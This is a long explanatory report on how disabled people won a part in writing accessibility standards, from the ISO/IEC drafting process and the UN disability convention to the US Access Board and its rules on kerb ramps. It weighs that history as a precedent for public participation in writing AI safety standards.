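# Disabled people's role in writing accessibility standards, and what it offers as a precedent for AI safety standards

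## What is a technical standard, and who usually writes it?

Accessibility standards are agreed documents that set out what makes a building, vehicle, website or device usable by disabled people. They specify, for example, the slope of a ramp, the width of a doorway or the contrast between text and its background. Engineers, architects and manufacturers wrote the early standards, and disabled people took part, if at all, as test subjects. Over six decades, disabled people pushed for a role in writing them. They now hold seats on a number of the committees that write these standards, and a majority of the seats on some.

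Standards bodies, governments and companies are now writing similar documents for artificial intelligence (AI). The people whose lives AI systems change, as patients, workers, loan applicants or benefit claimants, have a small part in that work, and the accessibility record may show how to give them a larger one. One large weakness of the comparison is that disabled people had organisations that could demand a seat and then fill it, while most people affected by AI have none, and many never learn that anyone used an AI system on them. How useful the precedent is depends partly on how standards are written and when outsiders can still change the text.

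A technical standard sets requirements or methods for a product, service or process. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law that governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use and that is voluntary to follow. Standards for plugs and sockets let a device from one manufacturer draw power from a socket made by another. Other standards describe how to run a test or manage an organisation. Most people who write standards work for companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research institute, describes standards bodies as typically reliant on employees of large technology companies, with minimal participation by civil society.

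### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva-based federations of national standards bodies, publish most of the best-known international standards. Since January 2026 they have worked under a single rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026). Other bodies' processes differ in detail, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six broad stages in all of them. The example used here to show the ISO and IEC process is an imaginary standard for testing the software a benefits office uses to compare a claimant's face with the photograph on an identity card.

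A proposal for a standard must come from a national standards body, a committee, its secretariat, the organisation's own management or certain outside organisations with a formal link to the committee. Members of the public cannot submit one. The countries that participate actively in the committee then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and enough of the approving countries promise to supply experts (four in a small committee, five in a larger one).

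Those experts form a working group and prepare a working draft. The experts whom countries nominate speak for themselves, not for their governments or national bodies. The group starts from a first draft or outline, which the proposer must supply, and works until it agrees on what the test will measure and which numbers count as a pass.

Their text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft for eight to 16 weeks of comment. The committee has to respond to every comment. When the chair finds that the members agree on the technical content, the text becomes an enquiry draft and goes to every national body, including those that never joined the committee, for a 12-week vote. The public can also comment at this stage. According to ISO, its members make the draft available to the widest possible range of people and organisations in their own countries and base their national votes on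 the comments they receive.

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 participating countries vote, 20 for and ten against. The draft meets the first condition exactly, but if no other countries vote, it fails the second because a third of the votes are against. If ten other countries also vote, all in favour, only a quarter of the votes are against and the draft passes. If one of those ten voted against, it would fail. Abstentions and no votes without technical comments do not count, so a country that objects on grounds of fairness has to put its objection in technical form.

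If the draft passes and needs no technical change, the standard is published without a further vote. Otherwise the committee may revise it and hold a final six-week vote with the same two tests. Nobody can make technical changes at that point. The secretariat files any comments for the next review, which may be years away, so a group that first hears of the standard at the final vote is too late to change it. ISO and IEC also cancel a project that has not reached the final stage within 36 months, though they may extend the deadline once by up to a year.

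### What "consensus" means

Standards bodies describe their documents as consensus documents. ISO/IEC defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important section of the "concerned interests". The process must also seek to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, compares the European Union's definition with the US government's, and neither requires unanimity.

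The definition's effect depends largely on the committee's leadership, which decides, case by case, which interests count as "concerned" and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. If the objection comes from elsewhere, the leadership records it and moves on. Otherwise, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal. Opposition counts as sustained only if someone has voiced it at minuted meetings, which leaves out anyone who never attended. Benefit claimants who dislike the face-matching test would need a representative at those meetings and a chair who accepted that claimants were a concerned interest.

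### Countries vote, organisations speak

The voters are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. Europe's main standards organisations for most products, CEN and CENELEC, use the same system, called national delegation. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) describes how each national body gathers interested parties in a "mirror committee", works out a common position there and takes it to the European or international committee. A disabled person, a trade unionist and a software company in the same country therefore share one vote.

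National standards bodies differ in how easy they make it to take part. The Commission's report drew on questionnaires answered by 35 national bodies and 161 companies, associations and other interested parties. Only 54 percent of the national bodies gave free access to drafts. About 90 percent kept track of which groups took part, but 60 percent had no remedy when a group was missing from a committee. Consumer and trade union representatives sat more often on advisory groups and management boards than on the technical committees that draft the standards. These answers probably make the system look better than it is, since people who fill in a questionnaire about standardisation already know that it exists. The Austrian, Irish and Cypriot bodies let everyone join technical committees free of charge, and the French and Danish ones waive the fee for civil society and academics.

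An organisation that wants to reach the international committee directly can apply for liaison status. In the fullest form, which ISO/IEC call category A, the organisation receives the committee's documents, is invited to meetings and can nominate experts to working groups. It may also propose new standards, and its comments should receive the same treatment as a country's, but it has no vote. A narrower form, category C, admits an organisation to a single working group, also without a vote.

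Patricia Shaw represented Equinet, a network of equality bodies, on the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. In *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?* (2024), Shaw wrote, "Liaison status simply allows you to participate," and explained that only national bodies could vote the standards through. This slightly understates a liaison's influence, because an expert who helps to write the working draft of a test may shape it more than a country that votes on it two years later. But category A liaison status is hard to get, and people who share a problem but have no formal organisation cannot qualify. An applicant must be a not-for-profit legal entity with members across the world or a broad region, relevant expertise and a process for reaching agreed positions, and two-thirds of the voting countries must accept it.

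### How a voluntary text gains force

Standards are voluntary by default. The simplest way to make one binding on everyone a law covers is for a legislature or regulator to cite it in a statute or regulation. The U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility guidelines, has used this method.

Public purchasing gives suppliers a financial reason to follow a standard. A ministry or city council writes the standard into its tender, and a supplier that ignores it loses the contract. Public procurement comes to around 15 percent of the EU's economic output, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. Suppliers that redesign a product for government buyers will often sell the same version to other customers.

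The third route, the presumption of conformity, is European. The law sets only broad "essential requirements", and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a "harmonised standard" that fills in the detail. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and published its reference, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but then it has to show that its method meets the requirements. Most companies would rather follow the standard, so in practice it is almost compulsory, even though it is legally voluntary.

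These arrangements may soon change. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed legislation that would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would also secure free access to standards developed under EU law and strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include civil society. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal, and interested parties are still lobbying over it. In the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, Small Business Standards and two other business groups asked for stronger representation of small firms. A week earlier the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had pressed the Commission on openness in AI standards, according to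 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### A number that decides who is harmed

In the European system, politicians make the political choices and standards committees work out the technical means. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that this division would hold for the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. For instance, the draft required a biometric identification system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and left others to work out what was appropriate.

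The face-matching software at the benefits office shows how much that phrase leaves undecided. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the office accepts everyone who scores above a threshold. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 genuine claimants and 50 impostors, the office turns away 50 genuine claimants and pays ten impostors at a low threshold, and turns away 300 genuine claimants and pays one impostor at a high threshold. The high threshold prevents nine fraudulent payments but leaves another 250 genuine claimants without money until someone corrects the mistake. An engineer can measure both kinds of error, but measurement can't settle how many genuine claimants it is acceptable to refuse in order to stop one fraud.

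The committee's second choice is whether to apply the limit to all claimants together or to each group separately. Suppose 60 of those 300 refusals fall on a group of 200 claimants whose faces the software reads badly, perhaps because of burns or facial paralysis. The error rate is 30 percent for that group and about 2.4 percent for everyone else, but the product still meets an overall limit of 3 percent. It would fail if the limit applied to each group separately.

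### Degrees of participation

People can take part in such a decision to very different degrees. The usual reference is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), which drew on American federal programmes for urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities. Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department, ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens held. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials only stage participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein classed as tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

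Disabled people who only supply data, by trying out a prototype while others record the results, are barely on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Consultation ranks higher, and the public comment period on a draft standard is a clear example. Arnstein complained, in a passage that Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* reprints, that consultation by itself "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". Standards bodies do slightly better, since an ISO or IEC committee has to respond to each comment it receives, though it may reject the comment.

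A seat is harder to place on Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein defined placation as the rung where people may advise but powerholders keep "the continued right to decide", and a liaison seat without a vote fits that description fairly well. A voting seat on a national mirror committee is nearer to partnership, where citizens can bargain. A majority of the seats is delegated power. A veto has no rung of its own, but it gives its holder something to bargain with, and under ISO and IEC rules no single interest has one. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. It mostly measures power over a decision, so a high rung doesn't guarantee a good standard.

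In participatory design, the people who will live with the result share in the decisions from the beginning, while the problem itself is still open. The practice grew out of Scandinavian workplace projects of the 1970s, in which trade unions and researchers planned computer systems together. It differs from consultation, although organisers often use the two terms loosely. In a consultation on the face-matching standard, the committee would publish its 3 percent limit and invite claimants to comment. In participatory design, claimants would help decide whether an overall error rate was the right thing to limit, and what the office should owe a person whom the software wrongly refuses.

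### What counts as an AI safety standard

In this report, "AI safety standard" means any standard or code intended to prevent harm from AI systems, whether the harm is discrimination, injury, misuse or people's loss of control over a system. The term covers four kinds of document, which differ a good deal in who writes them.

- A management-system standard covers the organisation and not the product: ISO (2021) defines a management system as the linked elements through which an organisation sets policies and objectives and the processes to achieve them, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the idea to AI.
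- A harmonised standard, in this field, is one that CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request so that companies can show that their systems comply with the AI Act.
- A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies may sign, such as the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted in a process that the Commission organised.
- A company's own safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply. The company chooses whom to consult about it, and can rewrite it without anyone else's vote.

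## What does "nothing about us without us" demand?

A standards committee does not have to invite the people its standards will affect, and under ISO and IEC rules a group that never attends cannot sustain an objection. The disability rights movement's best-known slogan, "Nothing about us without us", rejects that arrangement. Activists have used it to ask for anything from a hearing to control, and a United Nations treaty has made part of the demand law.

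### From the Polish parliament to South Africa

In 1505 the Polish parliament passed an act known as *Nihil novi* ("nothing new"), which barred the king from making most new laws without the nobility's consent. Poles came to paraphrase it as *Nic o nas bez nas*, "nothing about us without us". That "us" excluded most Poles, since the nobility made up only about a tenth of the population. Czechs later used a bitter variant, "about us, without us", for the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany without any Czechoslovak taking part in the negotiations.

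How the phrase reached disabled people is less certain. In *Nothing About Us Without Us*, the American disability activist James Charlton (1998) recalled hearing it in South Africa in 1993, separately, from Michael Masutha and William Rowland, two leaders of Disabled People South Africa. They had heard it from someone from Eastern Europe at an international disability rights conference. Charlton did not name that person, so the link to Poland is likely but unproven. In 1995 he saw a newspaper photograph of landless Mexican peasants marching behind a banner that read "Never Again Without Us", and took the South African slogan as his book's working title. David Werner, another activist, published a book with the same title in 1998.

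In *Nothing About Us Without Us*, Rowland (2004) set the slogan's adoption in the struggle against apartheid. Many leaders of Disabled People South Africa had been injured in that struggle, and Rowland put the movement at 10,000 to 12,000 activists at its peak. Activists once stopped rush-hour traffic in Durban to protest the government's handling of disability grants. They had concluded that disability was a matter of human rights, and that "doctors and social workers should not run our lives". The slogan, a phrase about consent to government, suited black disabled South Africans well because the state denied them the vote and professionals managed much of their daily lives.

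### The social model of disability

The movement's main argument for taking part in decisions is the social model of disability, developed in the 1970s by the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a small British organisation of disabled people. In November 1975 UPIAS met the Disability Alliance, an umbrella body that campaigned for a state disability income, and the two published a record of the meeting as *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976).

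UPIAS distinguished impairment from disability, two words that most people used interchangeably. An impairment is a missing limb, or a limb, organ or mechanism of the body that works badly. Disability is the disadvantage people suffer when society takes little or no account of their impairments and so shuts them out of ordinary life. For example, society barely excludes people with mild visual impairments, who wear glasses and are no poorer than anyone else. UPIAS argued that blind people and wheelchair users are poorer because of how society organises schools, transport, housing and jobs.

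When a flight of steps keeps a wheelchair user out of a library, whoever specified the steps has excluded that person. The wheelchair user can therefore claim a say in the design, partly because the exclusion is unfair and partly because they know something about the entrance that the architect may not. This claim is harder to make if disability is seen as a fault in someone's body, because then the doctor is the expert and asking for the patient's opinion is a courtesy.

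Both sides at the 1975 meeting accepted that disabled people should take control of their own lives "with the advice and help of others", but they disagreed about what this meant for an organisation. About 30 experts had worked out the Alliance's income proposals before it had a constitution. Peter Townsend, who spoke for the Alliance, said the experts were there "to give dignity to an exchange of correspondence with the Prime Minister". Vic Finkelstein of UPIAS objected that groups of experts speaking for disabled people would only entrench their disability. In the Alliance's defence, Townsend argued that a government could play small organisations off against one another but would find this harder with a single umbrella body.

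UPIAS wrote that disabled people needed "to become their own experts", and did not believe that an impairment alone made anyone an expert. It contrasted its own careful preparation for the meeting with the Alliance's improvised answers. People gain this kind of expertise by comparing their experiences and working out what causes them, which is hard to do without an organisation. A committee does not get that expertise by recruiting one disabled person and asking for "the disabled view".

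The social model has limits, since no change to a building takes away pain or fatigue. Townsend also objected that a social scientist could not easily separate cause from effect. The UN's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, the treaty that later made participation a legal duty, is more moderate. It describes disabled people as having long-term impairments that "in interaction with various barriers" may hinder their participation. It also covers mental and intellectual impairments, which the UPIAS definition left out.

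### Organisations of and for disabled people

At the 1975 meeting, Charles Taylor described the National Federation of the Blind as an "organisation of blind people and not for blind people". The international movement split over this distinction a few years later. Joshua Malinga, a Zimbabwean activist whom Charlton interviewed, attended a Winnipeg conference held by Rehabilitation International, which professionals dominated. By Malinga's count, 200 of the 5,000 delegates were disabled. The disabled delegates demanded half the places on the executive committee. When the conference overwhelmingly refused, they formed Disabled Peoples' International, which disabled people would run themselves.

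### Who drafted the UN convention

The two organisations later sat in the same drafting group. In June 2003 a UN committee of member states was deciding who would write the first draft of the disability convention. The *Disability Negotiations Daily Summary* (2003) recorded the delegates' debate over how many places to give non-governmental organisations. One proposal had offered seven and the latest offered ten, while Uganda and the disability caucus, an alliance of disabled people's organisations, wanted 12. China asked who would choose the organisations. South Africa warned that picking only international ones would leave the global South under-represented, and Jamaica quoted the slogan "nothing about us without us".

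Three days later the governments agreed on a working group of 40. The UN's *Decision adopted by the Ad Hoc Committee* (2003) gave 27 places to governments, 12 to non-governmental organisations, "especially organizations of persons with disabilities", and one to a national human rights institution. The organisations would choose their own 12 representatives, so governments could not pick the ones they found easiest to deal with. The UN's *Report of the Working Group to the Ad Hoc Committee* (2004) lists Disabled Peoples' International, Rehabilitation International, the World Blind Union, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry among them. The group met for ten working days in January 2004 and adopted its report by consensus.

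In the debate before the decision, the caucus called disabled people's participation so far "imperfect". The fund meant to bring disabled people from developing countries had not received enough money in time for the meeting. Many governments still had few or no representatives of disabled people's organisations on their delegations. The caucus asked for 12 experts of its own choosing, with assured funding, and warned that it would not recognise a treaty as legitimate if disabled people had not helped make it.

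It got the 12 places, but not everything else it asked for. The decision provided only that the fund "may be used" to support participants from developing countries, and it did not address who would be on national delegations. The working group could prepare a draft, but negotiating the final text remained the governments' job. The governments also wrote that these arrangements would set no precedent for similar General Assembly committees.

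Disabled people therefore did much of their work by persuasion. In Humanity & Inclusion's *Development and special atmosphere of the negotiations*, a collection of participants' memories, Silvia Quan describes learning that only states had "a voice and a vote". Quan first tried to influence government delegates and eventually joined a national delegation. Djikiné Hatouma Gakou, who worked within the Malian delegation, remembers campaigners drafting proposals while the governments took their breaks. These participants were proud of the result, but their recollections match the official papers on who held formal power.

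### What Article 4(3) requires

The General Assembly adopted the convention in 2006, and it came into force in 2008. The third paragraph of the UN's *Article 4 General obligations* requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children, "through their representative organizations". The working group's draft applied this duty only to the laws and policies that put the convention into effect. The final text extends it to other decisions on issues relating to disabled people. The draft also referred to disabled people "and" their organisations, where the treaty says "through". This change gives a disabled person who belongs to no organisation a weaker claim to be consulted.

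The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the convention, gives the fullest reading of the duty in *General comment No. 7* (2018). The Committee's general comments carry weight as interpretations of the treaty but, unlike the treaty, do not bind states.

On this reading, an organisation of disabled people is one that disabled people lead, direct and govern, and in which they form a clear majority of members. It should be independent of public authorities. An organisation "for" disabled people provides services to them or speaks on their behalf, and the Committee warns that it may put its own interests first. For example, a charity that runs residential homes has a reason to resist a policy of closing them. An organisation of relatives can count as an organisation of disabled people if disabled people want its support and the relatives help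 them speak for themselves.

Disabled people's organisations have begun to apply the test to themselves. The European Network on Independent Living (ENIL) said it would use the general comment to review its own membership, and would cite it against officials who defend a policy by pointing to a consultation with disabled people. ENIL interprets the comment to mean that no organisation may claim to represent all disabled people.

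Consultation must begin early and take place before a law, regulation or policy is approved. The Committee wants it to cover even the preparatory studies. By that measure, asking for comments on a nearly finished draft is too late. Public authorities should give priority to the views of organisations of disabled people on issues that directly concern disabled people, and explain how they considered those views and why they decided as they did. If someone disputes whether a measure affects disabled people, the authority must prove that it would have no disproportionate effect on them.

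The Committee says states should pay for travel and other costs of attending meetings and technical briefings, and provide sign language interpreters, meeting assistants and papers in plain language. They should also give organisations steady core funding, directly and without using it to steer what they campaign for. The Committee treats participation as a civil and political right that applies immediately, so states can't postpone it because budgets are tight. If an authority fails to consult, remedies can include suspending the procedure, sending it back to an earlier stage or quashing the decision.

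The Committee also says that participation produces better decisions. Its main example is the convention itself, which is a single case and also created the Committee. The legal argument does not depend on this claim, because disabled people keep the right to take part even when a consultation produces nothing useful.

### How far the duty reaches private standards bodies

The convention binds states, but most bodies that write technical standards are private. *General comment No. 2 (2014)*, from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, explains that states must set minimum national accessibility standards and ensure that private firms serving the public take accessibility into account. A ministry that writes its own accessibility standard must consult disabled people, since the Committee lists accessibility requirements among the issues that directly affect them. The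 ministry should also give disabled people's organisations the right to nominate members to the relevant committees.

A private committee drafting a voluntary standard has no such direct duty. The treaty tells states to "promote" universal design, meaning design that needs as little adaptation as possible, in the development of standards. The Committee adds that states should stop third parties from interfering with disabled people's right to be consulted. Neither requires a body such as ISO to include disabled people on its committees.

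The duty to consult disabled people can apply again when a government uses the private text. Suppose a ministry wants to require the imaginary face-matching standard, which lets a product pass even if it wrongly refuses far more claimants with burns or facial paralysis than others. The ministry could hardly prove that the requirement would not affect disabled people disproportionately, so it would have to consult them before approving it. By then, the committee would have settled on a single limit on wrongful refusals across all claimants. The ministry could reject the standard or add a condition, but it could not rewrite the text.

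The Committee asks governments to consult early, so they would have to act before drafting begins. They could make disabled people's participation a condition of funding or recognising a standards body, or of asking it for a standard. The European Union is a party to the convention, so one can reasonably argue that the European Commission should set such a condition whenever it requests a harmonised standard that affects disabled people. That is an inference from the treaty, and neither general comment states it explicitly.

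The rules on who may take part also conflict. The Committee says that states should not require organisations to register before joining a broad consultation, partly because some countries refuse legal status to organisations of people with intellectual disabilities. But only legal entities can have the fullest form of liaison with an ISO or IEC committee.

### A voice, a veto or control

Taken literally, the slogan requires only that people be present for decisions about them. It leaves open what they may do there.

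The Polish nobles' veto suited them because they wanted to stop a king from changing the law, but disabled people usually wanted the law to change. Buildings already had steps, and blocking a new building code would have left the steps in place. A veto is more useful against technology that has yet to arrive, such as the face-matching software, but it still doesn't let its holder write a better limit.

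Charlton calls the demand for control the theme running through all of the movement's work. Much of that control is over disabled people's own lives and services. Malinga had lived in an institution whose staff told residents when to eat and sleep, and few outsiders have a comparable stake in those decisions. A building code is different because it also binds builders, tenants and disabled people with other needs. Lowering a kerb to road level helps someone in a wheelchair, but it removes the edge that tells a blind pedestrian with a cane where the road begins. Both can say "nothing about us without us". If each has a veto, the crossing may never be rebuilt, but if only one has control, the other's needs may not be met.

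Rosangela Berman Bieler, a Brazilian organiser, changed her mind about this too. At first she believed that only disabled people should vote at the movement's meetings. She later told Charlton that disabled people should lead, but that others had a role.

The Committee says the duty to consult includes "partnerships, delegated power and citizen control", the top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder, but its detailed requirements are more modest. A government must listen to disabled people early, give their views due weight and explain its decision. It may still decide against them, but if it leaves them out, the decision may be overturned. In practice, this gives disabled people a strong voice and something like a veto over decisions made without them. Those who want a majority on a committee have to win it by other means.

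### Who is missing from "us"

Charlton's book says little about people with mental and cognitive disabilities, a large gap that Charlton admits. By Charlton's account, they form the largest category of disabled people. Almost all of the more than 50 activists Charlton interviewed in ten countries agreed that people with mental illness were the most isolated and the worst treated. Yet the book includes no one from the psychiatric survivors' movement, which had developed along similar lines. Deaf people are also under-represented, partly because a shortage of interpreters made them harder to find and interview.

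This weakens the book as evidence of what disabled people in general wanted. The people easiest to interview already had an organisation, a public role and a way of communicating that suited the interviewer. A standards committee will tend to recruit the same people. The UN working group did better, with places for psychiatric survivors and for Inclusion International, which represents people with intellectual disabilities and their families. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities later called for support, "sometimes extensive", so that people with intellectual disabilities can run their own organisations.

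A legal duty to consult does not by itself ensure that all disabled people can take part. Kocejko studied how disabled people in Poland took part in monitoring the convention in *Nic o nas bez nas*. Large non-governmental organisations and a circle of experts did most of the monitoring, and disabled people who faced several kinds of discrimination at once had almost no part in it.

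## How did disabled people gain a say in building and transport standards?

Disabled people were test subjects in the work on the first American accessibility standard. Congress later gave them seats on a federal board that writes accessibility rules, almost 30 years before the UN convention required governments to consult them.

### The Illinois ramp tests

In the 1950s Timothy Nugent ran a programme for disabled students at the University of Illinois. He thought wheelchair users could succeed academically if the campus removed its physical barriers, according to the university's *History of Disability and Accessibility Leadership*. The campus needed ramps, but nobody had good figures for how steep a ramp could be.

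The University of Illinois Library's online exhibit *Part Two* describes how Nugent's team tested ramps and turning space. The researchers built a ramp that could rise as high as one storey, and changed its slope and length by moving pegs in the posts that held it up. They timed about 75 students with varying degrees of disability as they wheeled up and down. The students and an examiner rated the difficulty of each combination of slope and length, and the examiner also noted how the effort affected the student. The team tested turning space with one fixed wall and three movable panels, and found that a small person in a wheelchair usually needed at least as much room as a larger one.

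The students gave opinions as well as times, but Nugent's team chose what to test and turned the answers into specifications. The standard's sponsors were a presidential committee on the employment of disabled people and the charity now called Easterseals (Bedigian, 2023, *History of the A117.1 Accessibility Standard and What's to Come*). Neither was an organisation of disabled people in the sense the UN Committee later used. The American Standards Association approved the standard, A117.1, in October 1961. Developing it took little more than a year, rather than the usual five to seven, because so much of the research already existed.

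Reviewers suggested no improvements to A117.1 when they examined it for the Americans with Disabilities Act three decades later, according to the library's exhibit. But the standard's committee eventually found, through research by Ed Steinfeld, that the dimensions suited only 50 to 60 percent of the wheelchairs in use, Bedigian reports. The 2017 edition lengthened the assumed wheelchair from 48 to 52 inches, which the committee expected would accommodate 75 to 78 percent of mobility devices. Wheelchairs had grown since 1961, so the Illinois team was only partly to blame for the gap. But 75 students at one university could not have represented all wheelchair users, many of whom were older or had weaker arms.

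### From a voluntary standard to a legal duty

In 1957, President Eisenhower honoured Hugo Deffner for promoting accessibility. Minutes before the ceremony, Deffner could not get into the building because it had no ramp, according to WBDG, an American reference site on building design. The incident led the presidential committee to take up architectural barriers that year. State and local governments could use A117.1 as a reference after 1961, but the standard was voluntary. Builders would have had to pay for ramps, architects could ignore the standard without penalty, and disabled people had no legal claim if a ramp was missing.

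Congress passed the Architectural Barriers Act in 1968. It required buildings designed, built, altered or leased with certain federal funds to be accessible, but set up no agency to check that they were. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 created one, now called the U.S. Access Board. Section 504 of the same act banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money, which covered schools, hospitals and city transport systems.

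Section 504 was a single sentence, and it had little practical effect until the Department of Health, Education and Welfare wrote regulations to explain it. In 1977, four years after the law passed, the department still had not issued them. The new secretary, Joseph Califano, wanted to review the draft, and disabled people feared he would weaken it. On 5 April demonstrators occupied the department's offices in several cities. The Washington protest ended after about a day, but in San Francisco more than 100 people stayed for over three weeks. Some went without their usual medicines or personal assistants. The Black Panther Party brought hot meals. Blind people, deaf people and wheelchair users, who had often campaigned separately, organised the occupation together.

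Califano signed the regulations on 28 April, without the changes the protesters had feared. The rules accepted A117.1 as a way for new buildings to comply, which gave the Illinois work legal force well beyond federal buildings 16 years after its publication. The protesters had demanded a signature, not committee seats, but in 1978 Congress added members of the public to the Access Board, which until then had consisted only of federal officials. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the sit-ins helped.

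### Who sits on the Access Board

J. J. Keller's *§792 — Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board* (2025), a compliance publisher's copy of the statute, shows that 12 federal departments and agencies, including Transportation, Justice and the Postal Service, each have a seat on the Board. The president appoints another 13 members from the general public, a majority of whom must be disabled. Before 1992, the law reserved six of the 12 public seats for disabled people.

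The law therefore guarantees disabled people seven of the Board's 25 seats, a majority of the 13 public seats. The public members can outvote the departments by 13 to 12, but only if every public seat is filled and all the public members agree.

Other rules also protect the public members' influence. Members elect a chair for one year, and the post alternates between a public member and a federal official. The vice-chair comes from the other group. At least half of the members needed for a quorum must be public members, and proxies do not count, so the departments cannot hold a valid meeting alone. The government also provides support that volunteers on ordinary standards committees often do not get. It pays public members for the days they work and covers their travel, and the U.S. Access Board's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Justification & Agency Performance Plan* (2026) sets aside money for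 live captioning and sign language interpreters at public meetings.

Disabled people can also hold the Board's federal seats. Judith Heumann, a wheelchair user who had helped lead the San Francisco sit-in, chaired the Board twice in the 1990s as the Education Department's representative, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Governing Access Board Chairs and Vice-Chairs*.

The Access Board's weak point is that the president chooses its public members. A president could appoint disabled people without the backing of any organisation, or appoint nobody. By contrast, disabled people's organisations chose their own 12 representatives for the group that drafted the UN convention.

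The Board also depends on other agencies, because its guidelines for buildings, streets and vehicles have legal force only when an enforcing agency adopts them (U.S. Access Board, *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2023*, 2023). (Its standards for the federal government's own digital technology are binding as soon as it issues them.) Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which extended accessibility duties to private businesses, the Justice and Transportation departments must use the Board's guidelines as a baseline. They adopted its first set for buildings within weeks in 1991, but adoption of later guidelines has taken much longer.

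### How its committees work

Before drafting a complicated rule, the Board often appoints a temporary committee of outside organisations. It publishes a notice of its plan, selects the members and gives them a year or two to meet. The advisory committee then delivers recommendations, and members who disagree can file a minority report. The Board writes a proposed rule, takes public comments and estimates the costs before issuing a final rule.

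In a negotiated rulemaking, the committee instead tries to agree on the requirements themselves. The Board used this method for playgrounds after an advisory committee on recreation failed to settle the requirements in 1994. A committee of seventeen met seven times between March 1996 and July 1997 and reached consensus. The Board approved a proposed rule at the meeting where it received the committee's report, and issued the final rule in 2000. Agreement doesn't always lead to a quick rule. Another group negotiated rules for trails, picnic areas and other outdoor sites and reported in 1999, but the final rule didn't come out until 2013 and covered only federal sites.

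The committee on pavements and street crossings shows how much influence such a group can have. The Board proposed rules for streets in 1992 but left them out of its 1998 rule, largely because the transport industry objected. It then produced videos, a checklist and a design guide for highway engineers, and in October 1999 it brought the opposing sides together on this committee.

The U.S. Access Board's budget document lists 31 members of the Public Rights-of-Way Access Advisory Committee, while the committee's report, *Building a True Community* (Barlow, Cannon and colleagues, 2001), lists 33. State highway officials, public works departments, architects and transit operators had places, as did Californians for Disability Rights and the American Council of the Blind (U.S. Access Board, *Public Right-of-Way Access Advisory Committee Members*). The committee met six times, once by teleconference.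 Fourteen participants drafted the report with help from the Board's staff, according to its title page. Ellen Vanderslice of America Walks, a pedestrian organisation, chaired the drafting group.

The Board based its 2002 draft on that report. The draft required tactile warnings where a pavement meets the street without a kerb, and audible and tactile signals for blind pedestrians. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2023), kept the warnings. According to the U.S. Access Board's summary, the rule also provides for accessible signals wherever a city installs or alters a pedestrian signal. These use sound and vibration so that a blind person knows when to cross.

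Blind people's organisations did not get everything they wanted. The American Council of the Blind had supported traffic signals at roundabouts, where cars may never stop. The final rule requires extra measures only at multilane roundabouts and certain turning lanes, and a city may slow traffic or alert drivers there instead of installing a signal that stops traffic.

The final rule also came 22 years after the committee's report. The Board revised its draft in 2005, formally proposed the guidelines in 2011 and suspended work in 2017 after President Trump ordered agencies to cut regulation. It resumed in 2021. The agency that manages federal buildings adopted the guidelines in July 2024, and the Transportation Department adopted them for transit stops that December. As of January 2026, the Board's list of adoptions did not include the Justice Department, whose rules cover most city pavements.

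### Curb ramps and the missing kerb

The missing edge at a dropped kerb, which Americans call a curb ramp, is a bigger problem for blind pedestrians when the ramp is gentler, because a gentler slope is easier to wheel up but harder to notice with a cane or underfoot. A ramp up a six-inch kerb is six feet long at a slope of 1 in 12, the usual maximum, and ten feet long at 1 in 20.

Blind people did not necessarily want the ramps removed. While the committee was working, the California Council of the Blind passed a resolution calling properly aligned ramps reliable guides to the direction of the crossing. But a ramp placed diagonally at the corner can point a blind person towards the middle of the junction.

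The proposed remedy for the missing curb edge was a detectable warning, a surface of small raised domes that a person can feel underfoot or with a cane. *Detectable Warning Surfaces*, from AER, an association of professionals who work with blind people, specifies a strip two feet deep across the full width of the ramp. The domes mark the boundary of the street and are not meant to show which way to walk.

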